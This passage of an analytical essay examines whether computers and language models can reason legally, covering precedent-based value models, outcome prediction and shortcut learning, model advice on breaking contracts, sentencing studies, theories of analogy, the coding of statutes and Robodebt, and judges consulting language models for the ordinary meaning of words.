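In *Abstract Weight Revisited*, García-Yzaguirre argues that abstract weight is more than a vague intuition because it expresses a provisional priority between two principles, regardless of how severely the particular case affects them. This clarifies what the number for abstract weight means, but someone still has to choose it. Alexy's formula does help locate disagreements. If Breyer and O'Connor had used it, they would have had to say which number they scored differently for section 10(c).

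### Values added to cases

Programmers have looked for these priorities in decided cases. In 1993 Donald Berman and Carole Hafner argued that programs such as HYPO, which compare cases by their facts, also need to represent the purposes behind the decisions. Their examples were three old disputes over wild animals:

- In *Keeble v. Hickeringill* (1707), a man who trapped ducks for a living on his own pond sued a neighbour who had frightened them away with gunfire, and won.
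- In *Pierson v. Post* (1805), a man hunting a fox on open land sued someone who had killed it and carried it off, and lost.
- In *Young v. Hitchens* (1844), a fisherman who had almost closed his net around a shoal sued a rival who had slipped in and caught the fish, and lost.

None of the plaintiffs had yet caught the animals, so possession does not explain why only the duck trapper won.

Trevor Bench-Capon and Giovanni Sartor developed the idea into a formal model in 2003, in which a factor favours one side because deciding for that side promotes some value. Insisting on possession promotes certainty and discourages lawsuits. Protecting someone's livelihood promotes useful work, and protecting people on their own land promotes secure property. The decision in *Keeble* implies that useful work and secure property together outrank certainty. In *Young*, both men were fishing for a living,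 so useful work supports both sides and certainty decides the case for the rival.

A ranking of values can apply to more cases than a ranking of factors. In Horty's reason model, a precedent constrains a later court only through the factors the two cases share. A program that ranks values can also use a precedent with very different facts, if someone has linked both sets of facts to the same values. People may disagree about those links. The dissenting judge in *Pierson* thought foxes were pests and that the law should encourage people to hunt them. A programmer who agreed could code the hunt as useful work, and *Pierson* would then imply that certainty outranks useful work.

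Matthias Grabmair's prediction system, published in 2017, added numerical weights, which it learns from decided cases. It represents how the facts of a trade secret dispute affect values such as confidentiality and fair competition, builds arguments for each side, and predicts the winner from the arguments' relative strength. It predicted about as well as other methods of the time and could also print the argument behind each prediction. Learning from past cases is one way to fill in inputs like Alexy's. But the weights describe how courts have traded one value against another, so if courts undervalued an interest, its weight will be too low.

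### Predicting a judgment and justifying one

Many prediction programs leave out the values and predict a case's outcome directly from its features. *Legal Judgment Prediction (LJP) Amid the Advent of Autonomous AI Legal Reasoning* (Eliot, 2020) describes an early attempt from 1957, when Fred Kort assigned numbers to the facts of some US Supreme Court cases and used them to predict the outcomes of others. By 1963 Stuart Nagel was comparing statistical methods on 149 civil liberties cases. A later model by Daniel Katz and colleagues correctly predicted 70.2 per cent of about 28,000 Supreme Court outcomes from 1816 to 2015, using only information available before each decision.

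These programs are more useful to Holmes's bad man, who only wants to know what will happen to him, than to a judge who wants to know what ought to happen. Eliot quotes an invented example in which a lawyer has had investigators follow a judge to breakfast. The judge favours plaintiffs 84 per cent of the time on days he eats at McDonald's, and defendants 90 per cent of the time on days he eats at Dunkin' Donuts. He ate at McDonald's this morning, so the lawyer asks him to rule for the plaintiff. If the pattern is real, a client deciding whether to settle should take it seriously, but it gives the judge no reason to rule either way.

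A predictor can score well by using anything that influences judges, including sympathy and prejudice. It also tends to favour existing law until a court changes it. A justification has to give the losing side reasons it can contest, such as a rule, a precedent or a policy. Descriptive realism, if true, would therefore help people predict decisions, but it would not show that any of them were right.

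Writing the reasons is also a separate skill. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested three language models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which includes writing a judgment. GPT-4.1 scored 37 out of 100 on that task, Claude 30 and the Polish model Bielik 8, and none passed. The models got 72 per cent of the facts right, but less than 40 per cent of the legal reasoning. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the scores are a poor guide to what models can do in late 2026.

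### Clues left in the judgment

Researchers now use language models to predict case outcomes. *LLMs4All* (2025) describes a shift away from hand-picked features, and *LegalEvolver* (November 2026) uses an AI agent that improves itself using a rubric. However, researchers can rarely get documents from before a decision, so they usually take the facts from the published judgment, whose author already knew who had won.

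*Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters, using 33,158 claims from UK Employment Tribunal judgments. Models used a short description of each claim and a summary of the facts to predict whether the claim would win, lose or end in some other way. Law PhD students who specialised in employment law made predictions from the same material.

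The researchers then looked for phrases that revealed the result, such as "claimant failed to". They found 200 among the 5,000 three-word phrases their best simple model used, and tested what happened without them. The scores below are macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights the three outcomes equally.

| Predictor | Score |
|---|---|
| Simple model, all phrases | 0.623 |
| Same model, giveaway phrases removed only for the test | 0.609 |
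| Model retrained without the giveaway phrases | 0.616 |
| Model trained only on the giveaway phrases | 0.561 |
| DeepSeek, shown five examples | 0.54 |
| Human experts | about 0.51 |
| DeepSeek, shown no examples | 0.47 |

A model given only the giveaway phrases beat the human experts, so beating experts on this kind of test does not prove legal skill. Watson and colleagues are also encouraged that the retrained model performed almost as well as before, and they conclude that it must have learned other useful signals.

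Some of those signals may be clues that the researchers missed. A language model picked the 200 phrases, and in a sample of 30, a law professor agreed with it only 53 per cent of the time. One of the phrases, "unauthorised deduction from", is also part of the name of a common claim about unpaid wages. Removing phrases also cannot undo the judge's choice of which facts to mention. A 2021 study of the European Court of Human Rights, which Watson and colleagues cite, used documents written before the judgments, and its predictions were less accurate. Those documents may also have lacked facts that came out later, which may explain part of the drop in accuracy.

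### Advice on breaking a contract

When researchers ask a language model for a decision instead of a prediction, there may be no correct answer to compare it with. Some unclear questions about contracts do have a correct answer. *Generative Gap Filling* hid terms that the parties to real contracts had negotiated, and language models recovered the hidden term nearly nine times in ten, while lay readers did so about half the time. Researchers can't check a model's answer this way when they ask whether a business should break a contract for profit, because that depends partly on values.

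Rizner and Krzus (2025), in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, put that question to five AI systems and collected 158,388 decisions. In each scenario, one party could make more money by breaking a contract and could fully compensate the other. The rate at which the systems recommended breach ranged from 3.9 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1 to 100 per cent for GPT-5, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 71.3 per cent.

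According to Rizner, who works for the legal software company Filevine, every model correctly calculated that breach became profitable at about $2,001. GPT-5's advice matched Posner's view that a contract is an option to perform or pay. Claude's advice was closer to the view of the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, who thinks that deliberately breaking a promise wrongs the other party even if they receive damages.

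Small changes in the question also shifted the advice. A clause fixing the damages in advance raised the rate of recommended breach by 8.9 percentage points on average, perhaps because it suggested that the parties had already allowed for breach. Telling the model to act as the client's attorney raised Claude's rate by 24.4 points, lowered Gemini's by 21 points and left GPT-5's at 100 per cent. The models may have differed in how they interpreted the adviser's role, as well as in how much weight they gave to promises. A business that buys one of these systems also gets its position on breach, even if the business did not mean to choose one.

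### Sentencing compared with 123 retired judges

When sentencing, a judge may also have to weigh punishment, public safety and the offender's chances of reform. Gazal (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' did, and every model stayed closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges did. Gazal concludes that properly prompted models can sentence more accurately than people.

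The result on consistency matters because offenders who did the same thing should not get very different sentences depending on the judge. The conclusion about accuracy is harder to accept. The study acknowledges that nobody knows the correct sentence, but argues that a model closer to the judges' average is closer to any plausible answer. That does not follow. Suppose five judges give sentences of 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 years, and a model always gives 9. The average is 8, so the model is 1 year away from it, while the judges are 2.4 years away on average. If the right sentence is 5 years, the model is wrong by 4 years and the judges by 3.4 on average. Distance from the average measures how typical a sentence is, and a typical sentence is good only if judges as a group are neither too harsh nor too lenient.

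A model can also give similar sentences for the same facts and still treat groups differently. In *Analyzing LLM Sentencing Variability in Theft Indictments*, Struniawski, Kozera and Konopka (2025) found that models' sentences varied with personal traits that should make no legal difference. *Is Artificial Intelligence Fair for All?* analysed 3,236 answers from six models and found that heterosexual defendants received longer sentences on average than LGBTQ defendants. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) directly test a separate question, whether models will depart from a rule to do justice.

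Models can also lean towards one purpose of sentencing over another. In *Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making*, Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini agreed with the human decisions in 56 to 68 per cent of 150 parole cases, and they consistently gave more weight to rehabilitation. Some parole boards might welcome that, but a legislature that prioritised public safety would not. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the evidence on AI in courts in *Man and machine* and found that it has so far had little or no effect on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

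## Is analogy a separate way of reasoning, and can a machine do it?

A program that applies a rule needs the rule, and a program that balances interests needs their weights. If analogy is only a mixture of these two methods, a machine that had mastered both could reason from precedent. Otherwise, a machine might be good at both and still be unable to reason by analogy.

### Alexander's objection

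In 1896 New York's highest court had to decide whether a steamboat company was liable for money stolen from a passenger while he slept in his cabin. The law was stricter with innkeepers than with railways that ran sleeping cars. The cabin was a private bedroom, like a room at an inn, but also part of a vehicle, like a berth on a train. The court called the steamboat a "floating inn" and held the company liable.

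Many lawyers would call this reasoning by analogy. Alexander (1996) argued in *Bad beginnings* that no such method exists. A green hat resembles a green truck, but in his view only a rule or a moral principle can make that likeness relevant. If the New York judges had a rule in mind, such as "anyone who lets private rooms for the night must answer for thefts", they applied it by deduction. If they thought that sleeping guests need protection from dishonest staff, they were relying on policy. Either way, the resemblance gave them no additional reason for their decision. Alexander accepts that precedents can bind courts, but only so far as the earlier court laid down a rule.

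Critics also worry that analogy hides choices. In 1914 California's highest court held the owner of an elevator to the strict standard of care that applies to railways. The court discussed earlier cases at length but never explained what elevators and trains have in common. A note in a law journal explained that passengers in both must trust the operator with their lives. Once someone states that reason, readers can dispute it, and the comparison with trains adds little.

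Alexander mainly criticized Brewer and Sunstein. Sunstein thought judges with different philosophies could still agree that, for example, a brooch found in a window frame is more like banknotes found on a shop floor than like rings found at the bottom of a pool. Alexander objected that on this account judges "somehow just grasp" which cases are alike.

Huhn's view that analogy links formalism and realism suggests a reply to Alexander. Comparing the steamboat with an inn draws attention to the guest's need for protection, which a judge might otherwise have overlooked. Alexander could agree that judges find principles this way and still deny that the comparison justifies the result. He seems right about justification, since a losing party can hardly contest a feeling of likeness the way it could contest a principle. But a judge must find a principle before defending it, and Alexander's objection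 does not explain how judges find one.

### What training lets a lawyer see

In 2017 Schauer, the defender of formalism, and the psychologist Barbara Spellman agreed with Alexander that every analogy depends on some principle, but they denied that people consciously look one up and apply it. They argued that psychological research shows people moving directly from one example to another, because training has made the principle so familiar that they do not notice it, much as an expert chess player sees a good move without reciting the principles of chess.

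One of their examples is *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932), a British case about a decomposed snail in a bottle of ginger beer. Unlike most people, a specialist in accident law would immediately connect it with a badly made car, because the buyer could not see into the bottle and cannot see a hidden defect in a car either.

Schauer and Spellman did not think lawyers were better than other people at analogy in general. Skill at analogy rarely carries over from one field to another, and one study found that law school had no significant effect on verbal reasoning, including analogies. In some fields experts even use analogy less than beginners do, perhaps because they know the theory and can apply it directly. On this view, knowledge of law is what distinguishes legal analogy. That is encouraging for machine legal reasoning, because a language model can learn a great deal of law from its training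 text.

The theory explains how comparisons occur to people but does not show that they are sound. Even a judge as experienced as Holmes compared compulsory sterilisation with vaccination.

### Stevens's model and Horty's

In 2018, Katharina Stevens set out analogy as a procedure in which the judge reads the precedent and the new case together. In Horty's reason model, by contrast, the judge takes a rule from the precedent and applies it to the new case. As Rigoni describes Stevens's model, the earlier opinion determines which features were most important to the decision, and the judge looks for a counterpart to each in the new case. The judge must follow the precedent if every important feature has a counterpart, the surrounding law does not forbid the match, and no relevant difference counts against the earlier outcome.

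Stevens gives the example of *Dillon v. Legg* (1968), in which California's highest court allowed a mother to sue for the distress of seeing a driver kill her child. The court said it mattered how closely the plaintiff was related to the victim. If the witness in a later case were the victim's kindergarten teacher, a judge who had taken "closely related" to mean related by blood might wonder whether it refers to the love that comes from looking after a child. Stevens thinks the great advantage of analogy is that it makes judges consider readings of a precedent that did not occur to them at first.

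Rigoni compared the two models and found no decisive winner. Stevens's model explains how a new case can change the way a judge reads an old one, which Horty's cannot do. Horty's model better explains how a rule gains strength as it prevails over more and more opposing reasons in a long line of cases. Stevens's model would be very hard to run on a computer. If each of ten precedents has four possible readings, there are 4¹⁰ ways to read the whole set, more than a million. Rigoni suspects that each model may fit some judges, or some areas of law, better than others.

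One of Rigoni's examples shows why counting similarities is not enough. In it, a pedestrian slips on ice outside a business, and neither of two earlier cases is binding.

| | Earlier case the pedestrian won | Earlier case the business won |
|---|---|---|
| Features shared with the new case | Fell on ice; ice covered the full width of the pavement; pedestrian was drunk | Fell on ice; neighbouring businesses clear their pavements; traffic cone in front of the ice; fell after business hours |
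| Number shared | 3 | 4 |

Counting favours the business. But if the width of the ice matters more than the neighbours' habits, and drunkenness matters more than the cone and the late hour together, the case the pedestrian won is the closer one. Horty's model could take such weights from other precedents, if there were enough, and Stevens's model could use findings about how people match situations. Rigoni also asks why similarity should decide a case that the precedents don't settle, when a judge could turn to morality or policy instead. Alexander would say that the judge has to turn to them.

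### The copilot who would not fly

Alexander had criticized Sunstein's early work on analogy, but Sunstein agreed with him that an analogy needs a principle, and used this to argue that computers could not reason by analogy. In *Of Artificial Intelligence and Legal Reasoning* (2001), Sunstein imagined an airline that dismisses a copilot for refusing to fly a plane the copilot thinks unsafe. The law lets employers dismiss people for any reason, with some exceptions. Courts have protected employees who refused to commit a crime, claimed compensation for an injury or helped the police. They have not protected employees who smoked at work, reported a bank's possible violations to a credit bureau or campaigned for a politician the employer disliked.

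HYPO, the program that argues from precedents about trade secrets, could list what a case like the copilot's has in common with each of these. Sunstein pointed out that two opposite principles fit all of them:

- An employer may never dismiss someone for reasonably judging that an action is necessary to save lives.
- An employer may always dismiss someone for refusing a reasonable order that concerns the job and does not require a crime.

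The copilot wins under the first principle and loses under the second. To choose between the principles, a court would have to ask whether protecting copilots makes flying safer or lets them ground flights for trivial reasons, and which principle fits better with the rest of the law. HYPO could do little to answer either question, so Sunstein regarded it as an improved research service that finds cases but doesn't reason from them.

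He limited this conclusion to the technology of the time. Asked whether computer programs could engage in legal reasoning, he answered, "Not yet." He thought a program could already settle disputes in which no plausible principle would separate the new case from a precedent. He also accepted that later programs might propose principles of their own, test their consequences and judge how well the principles matched a community's values.

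### A motor home in a car park

In *Reasoning with Legal Cases*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2019) were more pessimistic, for a different reason. Programs such as HYPO and CATO compare cases only after the facts have been turned into a list of legally relevant features. In a hard case, lawyers often need an analogy earlier, to decide which features are present.

Their main example is *California v. Carney* (1985). Police found marijuana when they searched a motor home in a San Diego car park without a warrant, which the law allows for a car but usually not for a home. The living area at the back could also be compared to luggage, which has more protection than a car, or to a glove compartment. The Supreme Court majority treated the motor home as a vehicle because its owner was using it as one, relying partly on where it was parked. The dissent compared it to a dwelling. Nobody had needed "location"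 as a factor before, because no earlier case had involved a motor home.

A program would need a great deal of everyday knowledge to make such comparisons, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon assumed that people would have to write it in by hand. The best-known attempt, Cyc, began in 1984. After 13 years it held almost a million statements about the world, including that nobody can be in two places at once. Even so, a US defence research project that used Cyc had to add about 80,000 more for its first year's test problem alone. Atkinson and Bench-Capon judged the task infeasible. They did not expect machine learning to solve the problem either, because it relies on past cases and the difficulty lies in new ones. They concluded that arguing cases where the rules run out "must remain the province of human lawyers".

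Language models have made the practical part of this argument out of date. They learn about motor homes and kindergarten teachers from ordinary text, and they can argue for any of the comparisons in *Carney*. Researchers have also used them on the problem of missing factors. *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Gray and others, who used language models first to identify known factors in case descriptions and later to discover new ones. Discovering new factors is closer to what *Carney* required. Zhang and Ashley, who found traces of legal factors inside small language models, looked only for the 26 that CATO already had.

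Atkinson and Bench-Capon made another argument, which holds even if a machine is given more knowledge. The justices in *Carney* knew what a motor home was. They disagreed about whether its design or its current use should count, and the law had no answer until the majority chose one. Anyone who classed motor homes as vehicles in a knowledge base would have taken a side in advance. This limits what a machine can predict in a new kind of case, but human lawyers face the same limit, so it is not a reason to think that only they can argue such cases.

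### Which differences matter

Lawyers also need to know which differences between two cases matter. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, a March 2026 conference paper, tested six language models on this. The models received trade secret cases described by CATO's factors, along with CATO's hierarchy, which links factors to broader legal concerns. The paper explains its three tasks with a simple example. In an earlier case, a company without security measures lost. Now another company is suing a former employee. The second company also had no security measures and had waived confidentiality, but the employee knew that the information was confidential.

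1. **Find the distinctions.** These are differences that make the new case stronger than the precedent for the side that lost before. The employee's knowledge is one. The waiver is not, because it makes the company's case weaker still.
2. **Assess one distinction.** The employee's knowledge helps to show that the employee had notice of confidentiality. Nothing in the precedent supported the company on that point, so its lawyer can emphasise the difference. If another fact in the precedent had supported the same point, the employee's lawyer could have played the difference down. Some links in the hierarchy are weak, and a strong fact on the other side can cancel them.
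3. **Find every significant distinction.** A distinction is significant if one side can emphasise it and the other cannot play it down. The model has to list all of them and nothing else.

Each task had 253 test items, and each case had four factors. A program worked out the correct answers from the formal rules.

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92.1% | 23.3% |
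| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 85.8% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3, reasoning version | 100% | 78.7% | 34.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 77.1% | 22.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 64.8% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3, without reasoning | 100% | 30.0% | 0% |

The drop on the third task is partly due to strict marking, since one mistake makes the whole list wrong, but this cannot explain all of it. Two cases with four factors each can have at most eight distinctions. If GPT-5 had judged each one as accurately as in the second task, with independent errors, it would still have produced a perfect list about 52 per cent of the time. Either the pairs of cases in the third task were harder or the models made more mistakes when they had to combine many steps. In one item, GPT-OSS-120B called a difference significant because it missed a fact in the precedent that supported the same legal issue.

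The title refers to the finding that models usually wrote more reasoning before wrong answers than before right ones. On the second task, GPT-5 wrote 45 per cent more reasoning when it was wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception and wrote slightly less. Hard problems both take longer and produce more errors, so the pattern does not show that longer reasoning causes mistakes. The version of Qwen3 trained to reason scored 79 per cent on the second task and the other version scored 30, which suggests that reasoning helps a great deal.

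All six models date from 2025, and much more capable ones have appeared since, so their low scores are not a good guide to what models can do in late 2026. The test also has little bearing on Sunstein's argument, because the models did not have to decide what makes a difference important. The researchers supplied the hierarchy and the rules for using it. The models had to apply these accurately, which is closer to formalism and which an ordinary program can do without error.

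Fungwacharakorn and colleagues combined a language model with such a program and tested it on invented credit card applications. They gave each earlier application to a separate language-model agent, which judged whether it was relevant to the new one and which factors the two shared. A formal procedure then worked out the decision. This did better than putting all the applications into one prompt when the new application had many factors, but worse when it had few.

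Here too a formal procedure defined the right answer, and a sensible lender might disagree with it. Suppose a bank rejected one applicant for a short credit history, then approved another who had a short credit history and a low income but had held a job for years. The procedure uses an earlier case only if the new applicant has all of its factors. If a third applicant had a short credit history, a long-held job and a good income, the procedure would follow the first case and reject them, even though their application is stronger than the one the bank approved. A language model that approved the third applicant for this reason would be marked wrong.

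### Choosing the principle

A current language model can do part of what Sunstein found missing in HYPO. It can propose both principles for the copilot's case and argue for either. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) still counts finding the principle that connects two cases among the hardest tasks for AI, partly because judges do not label which part of a judgment is binding. Human lawyers have the same difficulty and often disagree about what a case decided.

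It is harder to show that a model chooses well between principles. GPT-5 and Claude made such a choice when they gave conflicting advice on breaking a contract for profit, but neither that question nor the copilot's case has an established correct answer to check the choice against. Sunstein's claim that analogy requires a judgment of value therefore still holds, although programs can now make such judgments.

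Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, gives one account of where a model's values come from, comparing the text a model learns from to a judge's precedents. When several answers fit the patterns in that text, further training in principles such as helpfulness and fairness steers the model towards one of them. A model that ruled for the copilot might therefore be following a preference its developer trained into it. Whether the ruling made flying safer would depend on how copilots and airlines responded, which neither the model nor a judge could learn from the precedents.

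## Can the words of a rule settle a case before anyone exercises judgment?

In Sunstein's copilot case, a court has to choose a principle before it can decide who wins. Formalists argue that many cases don't need that choice, because the words of the rule settle them. A driver who goes 90 miles an hour where the limit is 55 has broken the law, whatever the judge thinks of speed limits. Fuller thought that even in that case the judge relies on some idea of what the rule is for.

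One way to test the formalist claim is to have people program the same rule separately. If the words of the rule are enough to settle a case, the programs should give the same results. Language models offer another test, because some judges hope to use them to learn what words ordinarily mean without relying on their own opinions.

### One speed limit, 52 programs

In 2013 Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tried the first test with a speed limit, which is about the simplest rule available. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) describes their paper, *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* The researchers gave 52 programmers the speed limits and the same record of a car's speed during a commute. Each programmer wrote a program to count the violations and issue tickets.

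*Can We Harness AI?* (Beyer, 2023) describes programmers who applied a speed limit of 55 miles an hour to a 66-minute drive. Some had to follow the letter of the law and others its intent. The driver rarely exceeded the limit, and never by more than 10 miles an hour. The letter group issued 498 tickets, about one every eight seconds, and the intent group issued one. Each programmer worked alone, so these figures are presumably averages.

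The instructions explain part of this gap, since the researchers told the two groups to do different things. But the letter of the law did not fix the number of tickets either. Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on an Oxford University blog, quotes the paper on one choice the programmers faced. The sensor took readings continuously, so they had to decide whether each reading above the limit was a separate offence. Suppose a sensor takes one reading a second and records 54, 56, 57, 56, 54, 56, 55 and 54 miles an hour:

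| How the program counts | Tickets |
|---|---|
| One for each reading above 55 | 4 |
| One for each unbroken run of readings above 55 | 2 |
| One for each run that goes more than 5 miles an hour over the limit | 0 |

The first two programs both apply the speed limit literally. The number 55 settles whether the car was speeding at each moment, but not how many offences the driver committed. Lawmakers had little reason to answer that question when a police officer took one reading and wrote one ticket.

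A formalist can fairly reply that a legislature could add a sentence saying that an unbroken run counts as one offence, and the programs would then agree on that point. The tolerance in the last row is a choice about enforcement rather than an interpretation of "55", since an officer who ignores a driver doing 57 knows that the driver is speeding. The experiment therefore does not refute the claim that words can settle whether someone broke a rule. It does show that a program needs answers to further questions, and that programmers with no legal training will supply their own.

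The researchers warned governments against leaving such coding to outside contractors, because small details call for decisions by someone with the authority to make rules. Harry Surden, a law professor who moderated the session, pointed out that TurboTax already contains many judgments about tax law, which the US tax authority accepts more or less without question.

When the researchers asked the programmers whether they would drive on roads policed by their own programs, nearly all refused. One agreed on the condition that she could add a secret exception for herself. In *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) later argued that governments should keep some inefficiency in automated enforcement as a safeguard against perfect enforcement. Their argument concerns how strictly to enforce a rule, so a formalist could accept it without conceding that the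 rule is unclear.

### Three coders and one Copyright Act

Legal training might prevent some of these differences. In *Encoding legislation*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) had three legally trained research assistants separately translate parts of Australia's Copyright Act into code. The assistants used Turnip, which handles rules and exceptions, as Catala does, and has symbols for obligations, permissions and prohibitions.

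In the first week the coders, who could not talk to one another, worked on the exceptions that let people use copyright material for purposes such as study, criticism, parody and news reporting. In the second week they met for two hours to agree on key terms, then separately coded the sections on what copyright protects and what infringes it. The researchers measured how many terms and rules each pair of coders shared. They then tidied the code, for example by correcting its format and putting verbs in the same tense, and measured again.

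| Average overlap between two coders | Week 1, no meeting | Week 2, after the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Rules | 0% | 1.01% |
| Terms, after tidying | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, after tidying | 16.85% | 38.72% |

These scores exaggerate the legal disagreement because the researchers compared the text of the code, not its results. One coder treated "research or study" as a single term, while another used at least eight terms, separating research from study and lecturing from teaching. In a section that did not apply to computer programs, one coder wrote "not a computer program" into the rule and another added a separate exception, and both versions were valid. Running all three coders' programs on the same disputes would show how often the outcomes differed.

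Some of the difficulties were legal, including vague words, ambiguous grammar and overlaps with other provisions. Australian courts also hold that a provision's legal meaning usually, but not always, matches its grammatical meaning, so a coder who follows the grammar exactly can misstate the law.

The overlap in terms rose sharply after the meeting. The study had only three coders, and the sections changed each week, so it cannot show how much of the rise the meeting caused. If the meeting was the main cause, the coders needed discussion as well as the words of the Act to reach that level of agreement.

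### Robodebt

The Australian government's Robodebt scheme matched welfare records against other data and raised debts against people it flagged as overpaid. A person's entitlement depended on their income in each fortnight, but the scheme often used a faulty calculation that took their yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly across the year.

Suppose someone earned nothing for 13 fortnights while on benefits, then earned $2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. Averaging assigns $1,000 to every fortnight, including those on benefits, and so produces a debt even though the person reported everything honestly.

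Witt and colleagues report that legal errors in the system led to hundreds of thousands of wrongful debts and a class action settlement worth more than A$1.8 billion. Justice Bernard Murphy called the scheme a "massive failure in public administration".

The law required fortnightly income and Robodebt used something else, so the case is not evidence that the statute was unclear, and a formalist can fairly blame the failure to follow the text. But the program's arithmetic was correct, so someone had to compare the calculation with the statute to see the error. The computer repeated that error for everyone whose income varied during the year.

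### A trampoline and a gun

Language models might help at an earlier stage, when people disagree about what a word means. Many American judges are textualists, who give a law's words the ordinary meaning they had when it was enacted. To find that meaning, they usually consult dictionaries and their own sense of the language. More recently, some have turned to corpus linguistics, which measures how people use words in large collections of text.

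These sources leave judges plenty of choice. In 2022 a Florida judge struck down a federal rule requiring masks on public transport. *Against AI Jurisprudence* (Pruss and Allen, 2025) reports that the judge found two dictionary senses of "sanitation", cleaning something and keeping it clean. Only the second would cover masks, and she chose the first because her corpus search suggested it was more common. Other scholars ran their own analysis and reached the opposite conclusion.

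Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, proposed language models as a further source in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024). James Snell had installed an in-ground trampoline, and the case turned on whether this was "landscaping" under his insurance policy. Newsom wrote a concurrence, which is a separate opinion by a judge who agrees with the court's decision. In it he described asking language models for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping", and gave several reasons for doing so:

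- The models learn from an enormous range of writing, from novels to online comment threads.
- They take account of the context in which a word appears.
- Anyone can use them.
- The process is more open than the making of a dictionary.
- They are probably harder to manipulate than dictionaries, at least if the judge records the research.

Newsom stressed that no judge should apply a model's answer mechanically. He wanted to add models to the textualist's existing tools.

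Newsom used language models again in *United States v. Deleon* (2024). Deleon had pointed a gun at a cashier during a robbery, and the sentencing rules increased the punishment if a robber "physically restrained" a victim. Newsom prompted three models, several times each, for the ordinary meaning of that phrase. In their responses, the phrase consistently required tangible force, through bodily contact or some device. This matched the dictionaries and his own intuition, and he concluded that the increase should not have applied.

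The agreement between the models and the dictionaries is weaker support than it seems, because the models had probably learned from dictionaries. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026) think it likely that models draw on what people have written about word meanings rather than on how people use words. Repeating a question shows whether the answer varies by chance, but not whether a different, equally fair wording would change it.

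Even a stable definition may leave the case open. If landscaping means altering land to make it more attractive or useful, someone still has to decide whether sinking a trampoline into a lawn does that.

### Nine wordings of one question

Purushothama and colleagues tested the effect of wording on 138 short insurance disputes, which other researchers had written from real policies. They asked GPT-4 and 14 open-weight models of at most 70 billion parameters about each dispute in nine ways. The plainest version asked whether the policy covered the person, "yes or no". Others reversed this to "no or yes", inserted "not", asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, or offered two options. They compared the probabilities each model gave to "yes" and "no" as its next word, so the models could not reason before answering.

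With the plainest wording, six models each gave the same answer to at least 127 of the 138 disputes, and three of those gave the same answer to all 138. Across the 2,070 combinations of 15 models and 138 disputes, the model's answer stayed the same under all nine wordings in only nine.

That last figure is a strict measure, because one inconsistent answer counts as failure. One of the wordings asks whether the model disagrees that the person is not covered, which would confuse many people too. GPT-4 gave the same answer to at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 disputes. But even without the four wordings that caused most trouble, the answers fully agreed only a third of the time. For one version of Llama 70B, changing "do you agree that John is covered?" to "do you agree that John is not covered?" caused a shift of 46 percentage points in the share of disputes in which it favoured coverage.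 A lawyer could therefore try several wordings and show the court only the one that helped their case.

The researchers also compared the models with more than 1,300 American English speakers, about 30 for each dispute. GPT-4 came closest to the human answers. With the plainest wording, its probabilities accounted for 60 per cent of the variation in how many people favoured coverage, compared with 52 per cent for an adapted version of Llama 70B and no more than 27 per cent for any other model. When the researchers used the human answers to choose the best cut-off between "yes" and "no", GPT-4 matched the majority in 83 per cent of disputes. Always answering "covered" would have matched it in 61 per cent.

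One of GPT-4's worst errors involved a sculptor, Belinda, who filled a bathtub with paint to dip her sculptures. The tub cracked and the paint damaged her walls. Her insurance policy covered a sudden flow of water "from an internal source, such as a burst pipe". GPT-4's answer strongly favoured coverage, but only 17 per cent of people thought the policy covered the damage.

The wording of the question may have contributed to this error. GPT-4 was asked to consider how ordinary speakers would understand "internal source", and a bathtub inside a house plausibly is one. The difficulty is that paint is not water, which survey respondents were freer to notice because they were given the policy and the story and asked whether the policy covered the loss. A judge who asks a model about one phrase has already decided that the case depends on that phrase.

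Purushothama and colleagues chose mostly models with little training beyond predicting text, because Newsom's argument relied on how much text models learn from. Their results are evidence against that argument, but weaker evidence about newer systems. In a follow-up study, Petersen and colleagues found that when GPT-5 reasoned before answering, its answers were fairly stable under rewording but still did not track human judgments well. More capable models have appeared since. The instability may prove temporary, but the mismatch with ordinary readers has so far lasted longer.

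### Would a perfect match be enough?

Pruss and Allen argue that even if a model could one day predict ordinary people's answers accurately, it could not make legal interpretation objective.

Their first reason is that words have meaning only in context, and someone has to choose the context. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court had to decide whether a 1964 law against discrimination "because of" sex protects gay and transgender employees. Justice Neil Gorsuch held that it does, because an employer who dismisses a man for being attracted to men would not have dismissed a woman for the same thing. Justice Samuel Alito objected that hardly anyone in 1964 would have understood the law that way. Both claimed to follow the text's ordinary meaning. A model could estimate what Americans believed in 1964, but it could not establish whether those beliefs should count.

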